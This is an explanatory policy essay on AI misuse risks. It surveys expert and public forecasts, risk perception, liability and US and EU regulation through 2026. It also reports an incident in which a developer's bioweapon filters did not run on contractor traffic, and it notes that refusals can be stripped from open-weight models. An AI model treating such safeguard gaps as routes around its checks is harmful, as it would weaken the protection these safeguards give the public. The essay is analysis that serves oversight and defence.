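Experts who study AI's dangers share the public's fear of malicious actors. When 272 of them each chose their three most worrying risks, they picked weapons and cyberattacks most often. AI researchers in general also worry about misuse, but apparently less than voters do, and they expect much more good from the technology.

### What do specialists in AI risk expect?

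*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham et al., 2026) surveyed the 272 experts using the Delphi method, in which experts answer questions, read one another's anonymous answers and reasons, and then answer again. They can correct misunderstandings and change their minds without having to argue with prominent experts. The survey had three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three.

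The researchers invited some of the panel by email and found others through colleagues' recommendations, professional networks and a public self-nomination form. Members needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk or governance. They came from 37 countries, though 79% were from Europe or North America. The panel was probably more worried than AI experts in general, because people who think AI's dangers are trivial are unlikely to spend years studying them or to volunteer for a survey about them.

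Each expert chose three top concerns from a list of 24 risks. Weapons and cyberattacks ranked first, chosen by 26.8% of experts, followed by concentration of power (23.5%) and disinformation and influence (22.1%). The top figure is about twice the 12.5% expected if everyone had chosen at random. But the panel was far from consensus, since nearly three-quarters of the experts did not choose weapons and cyberattacks.

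The experts also estimated how much harm each risk they knew about would do by September 2030. For each one, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage to something harder to measure, such as democracy. On average, the experts put the chance of catastrophic harm from weapons and cyberattacks at 21% if governments and companies took no new measures against AI's risks, and at 12% if they took pragmatic, cost-effective ones.

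The 21.0% covers financial losses as well as deaths, so it does not mean a one-in-five chance that a million people will die. A cyberattack could cross the financial threshold without killing anyone, and some experts may have added up many smaller losses. Saeri and colleagues raised that threshold from $10 billion because some AI risks already did more damage than that in a year. Americans alone reported losing about $21 billion to online crime in 2025. Much of that was fraud, which the study treated as a separate risk, but five years of losses on that scale would come to more than $100 billion. The category also includes both governments' autonomous weapons and lone attackers with chatbots.

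An average can also hide disagreement. If eight experts said 5% and two said 85%, the average would be 21%, although none of them gave a figure close to that. Saeri and colleagues found that their experts differed sharply over how likely catastrophes were.

These percentages summarise, in the study's words, "expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". There have been no AI-enabled attacks on this scale from which to calculate a frequency. The 95% confidence interval, from 15.1% to 27.5%, shows roughly how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts, but not how likely the experts are to all be wrong in the same direction.

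The experts may have overestimated the risks. Even with pragmatic measures in place, they gave each of the 24 risks at least a 5% chance of catastrophe. If the risks were independent, at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be about 71% likely. Saeri and colleagues rightly warn against combining the figures, because catastrophes would probably be linked, but 5% still looks high for the least worrying risks. People who have to divide 100 points among five boxes may put a few in the last one just because it is there.

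### Why are other forecasts so much lower?

*What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* describes the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 89 superforecasters and 80 experts made forecasts about global disasters. According to Saeri and colleagues, forecasts from this tournament and a similar exercise put the chance of catastrophe by 2030 at 0.01% to 0.35%.

Much of the gap probably comes from the studies' different definitions of a catastrophe. The tournament's definition required the deaths of more than 10% of humanity, or about 800 million people, within five years. COVID-19 killed millions, so a pandemic like it would meet the Delphi study's definition but fall far short of the tournament's.

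The tournament also ended before ChatGPT came out, and its forecasters underestimated how fast AI would improve. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, but the median superforecaster had expected this in 2035 and the median expert in 2030.

Estimates also depend on who is forecasting. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 20%, while the median superforecaster put it at 9%. Neither group's record is strong enough to settle the matter. Superforecasters have a good record, but mostly on political and economic questions over short periods. The experts came closer on the mathematics question, but Parry and colleagues found that superforecasters predicted the Active Site laboratory trial better than biosecurity experts did.

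In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters estimated the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median expert estimate was 0.3% a year, or 1.5% a year if AI gained several abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Over five years, those risks add up to about 1.5% and 7%.

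| Who forecast | Harm | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI risk specialists (mean) | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion lost, or similar, from AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks | 2025 to 2030 | 21.0%, or 12% with pragmatic measures |
| Biology and biosecurity experts (median) | Human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths | One year | 0.3%, or 1.5% with more capable AI |
| Forecasting tournaments | Over 800 million deaths (the 2022 tournament's definition) | By 2030 | 0.01% to 0.35% |

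The biologists' estimate is lower than the Delphi panel's, even though an epidemic needs to kill only a tenth as many people to count. If both groups are roughly right, most of the Delphi panel's 21.0% must come from cyberattacks, other weapons and financial losses rather than engineered diseases. All three forecasts could be about right, since an extremely damaging attack by 2030 can be a serious possibility while one that kills a tenth of humanity remains very unlikely.

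### Where do experts and the public disagree?

*Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 120 AI researchers and 400 registered US voters about 18 ways AI might harm society. Voters rated misuse, such as terrorists with AI weapons, as both more likely and more damaging than researchers did. Voters were more pessimistic about AI's dangers in general, but the gap was especially wide for misuse. Both groups thought outcomes like the collapse of civilisation were less likely than other harms but would do more damage.

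The researchers had all published at leading machine-learning conferences, so they understood AI but weren't necessarily experts on terrorism. They may also have been unrepresentative of AI researchers, since the team emailed 8,000 people to recruit 120. Gruetzemacher and colleagues couldn't tell whether the voters were alarmist or the experts complacent. Voters may be too afraid of vivid threats like terrorism, but people who build AI have reasons to play down its dangers. The survey also predates the AI-driven cyberattacks of 2025 and 2026, which may have changed minds in both groups.

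Many AI researchers are very worried about misuse, even if they worry less than voters do. In late 2023, Katja Grace and her colleagues at AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. Of those who answered the question, 73% thought that AI helping dangerous groups make things like engineered viruses deserved substantial or extreme concern.

*How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) most clearly shows how the two groups see AI as a whole. In 2024, Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 US adults and 1,013 experts who had written for or presented at AI conferences. The table gives percentages, and "highly concerned" means extremely or very concerned.

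| View | Public | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be good for the United States over 20 years | 17 | 56 |
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 11 | 47 |
| Highly concerned about job losses | 56 | 25 |
| Highly concerned about inaccurate information | 66 | 70 |
| Highly concerned about biased decisions | 55 | 55 |
| Little or no confidence in government to regulate AI well | 62 | 53 |
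| Little or no confidence in companies to use AI responsibly | 59 | 55 |

Impersonation was the clearest form of misuse in the survey. About two-thirds of the experts and a larger share of the public were highly concerned about it. The survey's specific concerns didn't include weapons or cyberattacks, so it can't confirm the difference that Gruetzemacher and colleagues found.

The experts are optimistic because they see bigger benefits to weigh against the danger, not because they think AI is safe in criminals' hands. 76% of them expected AI to benefit them personally, compared with 24% of the public. An AI engineer may worry about voice-cloning scams as much as a cashier does, but AI is likely to improve only the engineer's career.

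### Why do people fear these dangers in particular?

In "Perception of Risk" (1987), the psychologist Paul Slovic described how people judge dangers such as nuclear power, pesticides and cars. People dreaded dangers that seemed uncontrollable, deadly and able to kill many at once. They were also wary of dangers that were new, invisible or poorly understood. Experts' ratings followed expected yearly deaths more closely. Members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while experts ranked it twentieth.

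An AI-designed pathogen would be dreaded and unfamiliar, which may help explain why voters rate terrorist AI weapons as so damaging. But dread doesn't explain which AI dangers worry people most. In *What's scaring people about AI?*, Travis M.'s October 2025 survey of 403 Americans, scams ranked second out of 16 concerns and autonomous "slaughterbots" ranked sixth, even though scams are familiar and seldom deadly.

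Ignorance of AI doesn't seem to drive the fear either. In the same survey, people who said they knew a lot about AI were neither more nor less concerned than others, though only ten participants called themselves experts. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study in which people who knew more about ChatGPT saw greater risks in it. Slovic's idea of unfamiliarity is broader than a person's own lack of knowledge, because it also includes dangers that are new to science.

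People also take harm more seriously when someone intends it. In experiments Daniel Ames and Susan Fiske published in 2013, participants judged the same damage to be worse if they read that somebody had caused it on purpose. Those experiments weren't about AI, but Travis M.'s results fit the pattern. The top three concerns were misinformation, scams and authoritarian control, which mostly involve people who mean to deceive or dominate others, while superintelligence came thirteenth. But scams are already common, so people may just worry more about dangers that already exist. A better test would describe the same hospital blackout to one group as sabotage, to another as an accident and to a third as the work of a rogue AI.

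Extra concern about deliberate harm isn't necessarily a mistake. Unlike a storm, an attacker may look for the hospital with the weakest generator, and can try again if the first attempt fails.

Personal experience of scams probably contributes to the public's fear, but the evidence for this is thin. In 2025, the FBI received about one complaint mentioning AI for every 12,000 American adults, though many scams go unreported and people also hear about them from friends and relatives. Travis M. found that 43% of participants were more worried about AI's effects on society than on their own lives, while only 2.4% were more worried for themselves. This makes it unlikely that the fear comes mainly from people's own misfortunes.

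News coverage can change what people think AI is able to do. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) showed some participants headlines about AI as a threat to humanity. They rated AI's ability to cause such a disaster about a quarter of a point higher, on a five-point scale, than people who saw no headlines. The effect of five headlines is small, but people read the news for years. Travis M.'s participants, however, were no more concerned about AI in general after reading descriptions of all 16 dangers, perhaps because they already knew about most of them.

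Stories about everyday dangers may raise more concern than stories about the end of the world. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and concluded that concern rises when messages are about harms such as lost jobs, damaged relationships and poor mental health. Some of the researchers work for advocacy groups, which want to know what will mobilise the public. If the same is true of misuse, a news story about a mother hearing her daughter's cloned voice could frighten more people than one about a possible pandemic, but the study did not establish that.

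Distrust of companies and the government can't by itself explain why the public is gloomier than the experts, because the experts in Pew's survey had nearly as little confidence in them. But distrust may affect the public more. In a study of other hazards published in 2000, the psychologists Michael Siegrist and George Cvetkovich found that people who trusted the authorities saw less risk, but mainly when they knew little about the hazard. Most people have to rely on what companies tell them about an AI model, while researchers can judge for themselves what it can do. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it comes almost entirely from other technologies.

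### Do warnings of catastrophe serve AI companies?

Some critics see warnings of catastrophe as a form of advertising. A company that warns that its model could help someone build a weapon is also telling investors that the model is powerful. Such warnings may also encourage governments to pass rules that only rich companies can afford to follow, or to restrict the open-weight models that compete with those companies' products.

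AI companies have a commercial interest in warning about misuse, as when Anthropic advises defenders to use more AI. But they also have reasons to keep quiet, since a warning can lead to regulation, lawsuits and lost customers. Their motives don't show whether a warning is true, so it is more useful to ask whether people with nothing to sell agree. Britain's NCSC agrees about cyberattacks, while the independent evidence on biological weapons is weaker. The Delphi panel shared much of the companies' alarm, but it also placed developers of general-purpose AI among those most responsible for dealing with the dangers, a finding unlikely to help those companies sell AI.

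*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions each step of the critics' argument that talk of existential risk has increased hype and investment, and that this distracts from the harm AI does today. The investment may have come first, since ChatGPT attracted money to AI and the rapid development that followed gave people more reason to worry about existential risk. Even if the talk brought in money, critics would still have to show that the money caused a distraction. The paper accepts that technology executives could cause one when they resist regulation and promise to regulate themselves instead.

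### Do they distract from present harms?

A 2023 editorial in *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, a reply, notes that the editorial called for serious discussion of "actual risks" instead.

Misuse falls on both sides of this dispute, because fraud and cyberattacks are doing harm today, while an AI-assisted pandemic is still only a possibility. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that Britain's House of Lords warned against letting exaggerated fears for human existence distract policymakers, but counted cyberattacks and terrorist content among the near-term risks. Much of the scepticism about AI doom doesn't apply to misuse. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, criticises the argument that AI will rapidly improve itself, become superintelligent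 and destroy humanity. Even if he is right, a criminal could still use less capable AI to shut down a hospital.

Hoes and Gilardi tested the distraction claim in three experiments in 2024, with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines about existential risk, others read about immediate harms or AI's benefits, and a control group read none. If talk of existential risk is a distraction, the people who read about it should have become less concerned about immediate harms.

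They did not do so consistently. In the second experiment, they rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance after correction for multiple comparisons. In the larger third experiment, the effect disappeared. Participants also still thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* cites the study to support the broader claim that concern about one danger of AI usually adds to concern about others.

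The experiments are good evidence that frightening headlines do not immediately push other problems out of people's minds. They tell us less about misuse, because the existential headlines were about AI that escapes human control, while some kinds of misuse, such as deepfakes, fall under what Hoes and Gilardi call immediate risks. Researchers would have to run a new experiment to find out whether stories about bioweapons make people care less about scams.

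People can also worry about several things at once more easily than institutions can work on them. A government department with ten AI specialists, for example, has to decide how many will work on pandemics and how many on fraud. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments do not settle how AI narratives affect funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential plans for governing AI can make well-documented harms less visible.

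Such a distraction might show in the AI companies' safety frameworks, which have thresholds for biological weapons but none for fraud. But there are practical reasons for that choice, so it doesn't prove that attention to one danger reduced attention to the other. Budgets would be a better test. If fraud investigators lost staff to pay for more work on catastrophic misuse, the critics would have evidence that no experiment with headlines could provide.

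## What does the public want done, and would it stop malicious actors?

Most Americans want someone other than AI companies to set AI safety rules, and want the companies to pay for harm. Such measures could hinder malicious actors who use a company's service or are waiting for its next open-weight model. But these measures can't do much about someone who has already downloaded a capable model, so the obstacles to that person have to come from outside the AI industry.

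### What do Americans ask for?

In a September 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 86% of US adults supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development, while 9% opposed it. On the pace of AI, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated, and another 47% wanted them to slow down.

That is overwhelming support for a vague proposal. The question didn't specify who would write the standards or what dangers they would cover. A father worried about what chatbots tell his children could support them as readily as someone worried about terrorists.

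The Anthropic Public Record asked Americans to pick the three things that would best ensure AI was developed in humanity's interest. The four most common choices were holding AI companies legally liable for harm (47%), putting safety before growth (44%), independent watchdogs with real power (29%), and slowing development for safety (27%).

The same people had little trust in the institutions that might do this work. Only 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about the technology, and only 20% trusted the federal government, although 71% wanted government involved. They trusted independent experts most, at 43%. This may be part of the appeal of liability, since a victim who can sue doesn't have to trust a company or a regulator.

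The AI Policy Institute, an American group that advocates stronger regulation, asked about more specific measures. The table shows results, in percentages, from its *AI Toplines* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June.

| Proposal | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|
| Companies must test the most powerful systems before release, including for use by "bad actors" | 71 | 13 |
| Companies must protect advanced models from foreign governments | 70 | 14 |
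| Formal safety review before release | 65 | 19 |
| Export controls on AI software and hardware | 64 | 16 |
| Government safety testing before release | 59 | 23 |
| Shared safety standards with other countries | 55 | 26 |

Testing was 12 points more popular in the first row than in the fifth. One reason may be that the first question described tests to "ensure these systems cannot be weaponized by bad actors", which no test can do. Another may be that companies would run those tests, while government experts would run the ones in the fifth row. More Republicans (65%) than Democrats (56%) supported government testing, perhaps because a Republican administration would oversee it.

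The group gave respondents arguments for and against each proposal in the table, but it was less careful elsewhere. One question offered a choice between safety requirements for developers and no regulation, with "all responsibility for illegal activity" falling on users. The first option's description mentioned preventing bioweapons, and 78% chose it, while 8% chose the second. A voter who wanted light rules for developers and long prison sentences for criminals had no suitable answer.

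When the only options were required and voluntary government review, 65% preferred required review and 22% voluntary. The survey had no questions about open-weight models or checks on people who order DNA, so it doesn't show whether voters would support two of the measures that matter most for biological weapons.

### Which measures reach which actors?

The table compares how each measure affects the sacked technician using a closed model, the extremists' programmer running a downloaded model, and a hostile state that has trained its own.

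| Measure | Technician | Programmer | Hostile state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Helps if the developer acts on the results | Could keep a more dangerous model from her, but does nothing about the one she has | None |
| Refusals, filters and account checks | Direct obstacle | None | None |
| Protecting model weights | Keeps him from getting a stolen copy | None on the model she has | Makes it harder to steal a better model |
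| Limits on open release | None while he uses a closed model | Only on future models | Small |
| Screening DNA orders | Obstacle to a biological attack | Obstacle to a biological attack | Small, because it can make its own DNA |
| Faster software repair | Obstacle to hacking | Obstacle to hacking | Partial obstacle to hacking |
| Policing | Can stop or deter him | Can stop or deter her | Almost none |

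Testing a model before release helps only if somebody acts on the result. If testers find that a closed model gives dangerous help, the developer can add filters and improve them later. The developer of an open-weight model has to decide what to do before anyone downloads it. Testers of an open-weight model also need to remove its refusals first, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, because a malicious programmer will do the same.

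Protecting model weights from theft is popular, but the survey presented it as a defense against foreign governments, which RAND judged the hardest thieves to stop. Better security is more likely to stop criminals and dishonest employees.

A weaker developer can also get some of a closed model's ability without stealing the model, by training on its answers (distillation). In July 2026, four members of Congress from both parties introduced a bill against this practice. According to the Office of Sen. Adam Schiff (2026), it would let AI companies and security researchers share information about foreign adversaries' attempts at distillation. If the bill worked, open-weight models might fall further behind, which would give hospitals and software companies more time to prepare, but the programmer's current model would remain as capable as it is now.

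Screening DNA orders works regardless of which AI model the attacker used. A person who wants to build a virus from its genetic sequence usually has to buy pieces of DNA, and the supplier can check both the sequence and the customer. This stops only people who order from a supplier that checks. Screening software also has to be updated as AI improves. In 2025, a team led by Microsoft reported that toxic proteins redesigned with AI could get past the software, and that an update then caught most of them. Screening doesn't help against chemical weapons, which need no DNA.

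Fixing software faster also protects a hospital from both the technician and the programmer. This is harder for voters to demand because it depends on thousands of organisations with too few technical staff, rather than on six or seven famous companies.

Policing can reach the programmer too. No AI company can see what she types, but the company she rents her machines from has her payment details and can cut her off. Police can do little about hackers whom a foreign government shelters. The threat of prison also doesn't deter a person who expects to die, and the attackers in Las Vegas and Palm Springs both killed themselves.

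### Would liability make companies more careful?

Making developers liable doesn't put any obstacle in front of a malicious actor. It gives developers a financial reason to do so.

In a hypothetical case, a safeguard costs a company $10 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $1 billion attack from 3% to 1%, preventing an average of $20 million of harm a year. A company that has to pay for all the harm will buy the safeguard, because it saves more than it costs. But if victims can prove the company's responsibility in only one case out of four, the company saves just $5 million a year and is better off without the safeguard.

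Causation is likely to be hard to prove. After the shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI said ChatGPT had given only widely available facts. A court would have to decide whether the attack would have gone differently if ChatGPT had not provided them, which is the same problem that makes uplift hard to measure.

Liability also becomes a weaker deterrent as the harm grows. A company worth $1 trillion can't pay for a pandemic that costs $10 trillion, so it has no financial reason to care about the other $9 trillion. A company can afford to compensate fraud victims, but each victim may have lost too little to hire a lawyer and may not know which model the fraudster used.

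The threat of a lawsuit can affect only the decision to publish an open-weight model. It might make an American company hesitate, but an American victim would find it much harder to collect damages from a developer in China, and the volunteers who modify and repost models may have no money to pay them.

### A filter that did not run

From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on the traffic of contractors who helped train and test its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that roughly 50,000 people had this access and produced about 133 million exchanges. Anthropic disclosed this in its August 2026 risk report.

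The gap opened in the same month that Anthropic first deployed models with these filters. Outside firms vetted the contractors, and many had no checks that could have stopped even the less skilled attackers Anthropic plans for. Anthropic thinks a malicious actor could probably have got a job at one of these firms.

Anthropic reviewed the traffic and found no clear misuse. Its Claude Sonnet 5 model checked everything the contractors had typed and marked 1,197 conversations as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them. Of the other 440, all but 62 came from exercises in which people deliberately tried to get dangerous answers. Staff read those 62, along with 30 of the exercises, and found a handful of conversations that could have had either a legitimate or a harmful purpose.

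This is fairly good evidence that nobody openly used the gap to plan a weapon. It is weaker evidence that no trained scientist did so through questions that looked like ordinary research, since a model searching for harmful biology could miss them. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased the danger to the public, partly because most of the conversations were short.

A second failure involved the same platforms. In April 2026, an outsider told Anthropic that a few contractors had used its models without permission. These included Mythos Preview, then among Anthropic's most capable models, which the contractors could access without the blocking filters for about two weeks. Anthropic had not detected the problem itself, but contained it within 90 minutes of the tip.

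Tests of how well a filter recognises dangerous questions would not have found either problem, because the filter wasn't there. To find them, someone had to list every way of reaching the model and check each one. Anthropic's previous risk report, in February, did not cover the contractor platforms. The company has since raised its assessment of the risk its models posed in February from "very low" to "low", and it says the discovery makes it more likely that other unknown gaps exist.

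That supports the public's wish for independent checks, provided the inspectors can see more than the product customers use. The trust that helps oversee Anthropic can order an outside audit of the risk reports, but as of August it had not done so.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) credits Anthropic with revealing a lot that it didn't have to. The Next Web says no rival has published anything comparable about its safeguards. Other companies may have avoided such mistakes or may not have looked for them.

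### If malicious actors will build it anyway, does restraint only help them?

A common objection to all these measures is that criminals and hostile governments won't obey them. Set out in full, the argument goes like this:

1. Malicious actors will build dangerous AI whatever careful developers do.
2. Restraint leaves careful developers, and the people who rely on them, with less capable AI than they would otherwise have.
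3. People with less capable AI are worse at defending themselves.
4. Therefore restraint helps malicious actors and protects nobody from them.

Premise 1 is false for most malicious actors, because they can't train a leading model and have to use what somebody else built. Their access to AI therefore depends on what developers, careful or careless, choose to sell or publish.

A defender of the argument can replace "build" with "get", since one careless developer is enough to supply everybody. That version is much harder to dismiss, and Anthropic uses something like it to explain why it won't commit to the strictest measures alone. But malicious actors would still have to wait for the careless developer, and how long they wait depends partly on how much that developer relies on careful developers.

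Suppose the first closed model that can take over a typical hospital's network would come out in January, and an open-weight model with the same ability in June. Careful developers then delay the closed model by six months, to July. If open-weight developers depend entirely on copying the leaders, their model is also delayed by six months, to December, and hospitals have six more months before attackers get it. If they don't depend on the leaders at all, their model still comes out in June, and attackers have it a month before hospitals can use the closed one.

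In an intermediate case, the open-weight model might come out three months later, in September. Hospitals would then have three more months before attackers could download it, but they would have the closed model to themselves for only two months instead of five. Whether that is a good trade depends on whether they need more time or better software.

Chinese developers probably rely on American models in part. The forecast that a crackdown on distillation would put Chinese models further behind makes sense only if their developers have been relying on American models to some extent. But they also have their own researchers and methods, so they would not stop developing AI if the Americans did.

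Premise 2 is true of a pause in development but not of most measures people want. A developer can test a model for a month while trusted defenders use it to repair their software. A company that keeps its weights private can still sell access to hospitals. But filters hinder defenders when they block legitimate questions.

Premise 3 holds for hacking but much less well for biological weapons. A better model might speed up work on a vaccine, but people would still have to test it, manufacture it and give it to millions of patients while the disease spread.

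Safeguards can be useful even if some malicious actors get dangerous AI anyway. A lock that a professional burglar can pick still keeps out most other people. If filters stop the technician but not the programmer, they prevent one of the two attacks.

The argument is most convincing for rich states, which can train their own models and will not submit to American safety tests. It is a reason for a government to want agreements it can verify and to worry about a long pause that only its own companies observe, but it is not a reason to leave out the filters that stop a fired technician.

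Not all companies have found the argument decisive. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive called on the industry to slow down, and OpenAI joined Anthropic in pledging to do so. Voters seem to give the argument some weight. The AI Policy Institute told them that international standards might slow America down while "adversaries like China continue developing AI without restrictions". The standards had 55% support, the lowest of any proposal in the table, although the question also raised the prospect of foreign influence over American companies.

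The idea that other countries have acted first has a larger effect on opinion about weapons. Gallup, working with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank concerned with American competitiveness, asked Americans whether the United States should develop autonomous weapons that use AI. Vigers and Lall report in *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts* that 39% were in favour and 48% against. When people were asked to suppose that other countries had already developed such weapons, 53% were in favour and 32% against.

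At least one American in seven therefore changes position depending on what other countries do. These people might be content if no country had the weapons, but a rumour that China was building them could be enough to win their support. Many Americans may be ready to believe such a rumour, since 87% in the same research thought it at least somewhat likely that foreign governments would attack the United States with AI within 20 years. If citizens of other countries feel the same way about the weapons, each government can justify its own programme by pointing to the other's, even though most people on both sides would have preferred that neither country had the weapons.

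People can support matching a rival's weapons without opposing safety rules. A voter may want the army to have whatever China's army has and also want OpenAI to test whether its chatbot would help someone make anthrax.

### What is law in December 2026?

The European Union has the strongest law in force. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself, and order a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

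The Act gives developers of the most capable models extra duties to assess and reduce large-scale risks, including those from misuse, and to protect the models from theft. These duties apply even if the developers publish the weights. But the Commission can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. The Act also doesn't cover systems used only for military or national security purposes, so it does nothing about a hostile state's AI weapons.

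Congress has passed no comparable law. But the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for the most powerful models. Such laws can expose a careless developer, and a report of one attack may help others prevent the next, but the laws fall short of the test before release that most voters want.

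The federal government relies on voluntary arrangements. In June, President Trump signed an executive order setting up voluntary federal agency reviews of new frontier models, Roll Call reported. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged him to publish the still-confidential framework for these reviews. Without the framework, outsiders couldn't judge whether the reviewers were looking for the right dangers.

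On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general). Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, describe its commitments as voluntary. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that they cover internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms more critically as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

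The accord may still help against misuse of closed models. The White House has given the companies until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, who might find a gap like the one on Anthropic's contractor platforms. But the accord places no obligations on Moonshot or any other foreign company that publishes its models' weights.

### What is Congress considering?

Three bills would go further, but none is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have advanced models evaluated, and let the government block dangerous ones (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

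The SAFE AI Act is the strictest proposal and the only one with sponsors from both parties. Its three sponsors announced it on 19 November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026), and it is still a discussion draft. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models both before internal use and before release. Testing before internal use matters for misuse because employees, contractors and thieves can reach an unreleased model.

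Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, while Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Both would leave the evaluations to independent organisations. The public may favour this, since it trusts independent experts twice as much as the federal government.

| Measure | Status | Misuse of closed models | New open-weight models |
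|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Law | Developers must reduce large-scale risks | Same duties for the most capable models on the EU market |
| Laws of three US states | Law | Disclosure and incident reports | Disclosure and incident reports |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Audits and internal controls at six companies | Only if one of the six publishes the model |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill | Independent evaluation, power to block | Could block a release by a developer within US reach |
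| MONITOR Act | Bill | Approval before release | Could refuse a release by a developer within US reach |
| SAFE AI Act | Draft bill | Government testing, power to block | Could block a release by a developer within US reach |

The laws and bills also leave gaps in how they define the dangers and developers they cover. The July text of *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), which Trahan has since revised, defines a catastrophic risk as one of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. That threshold is far below the thousands of deaths in OpenAI's definition of severe harm, so the bill would cover much smaller attacks. But it would not cover a million separate scams, however much they cost in total, because they are not a single incident.

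That text applied to anyone who trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, an analysis of the bill. Developers with at least $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in spending on AI development over three years had larger duties, including an annual independent audit. By the rule of thumb for training, Llama 3.1 used about two-fifths of the 10²⁶ operations, and each *Deep Ignorance* model used less than one four-thousandth. A limit like this spares universities and small companies much paperwork, but a small model built to design toxic molecules would fall far below it.

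Congress is also considering the liability that so many Americans want. Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. That clearly covers a model that accidentally breaks into a company during a test, but less clearly covers one that breaks into a hospital on a criminal's instructions, because the criminal intended that action.

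None of these bills will be easy to pass. In September, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, and the SAFE AI Act has one Republican backer. Even if Congress passed that act in January 2027, most of its measures would not begin until July 2028, although the Commerce Secretary could almost immediately issue emergency orders to halt a model. If open-weight models are still four to seven months behind closed ones in July 2028, malicious actors will be able to download the equivalent of closed models released between December 2027 and March 2028, and the new regulator will be unable to recall those copies.
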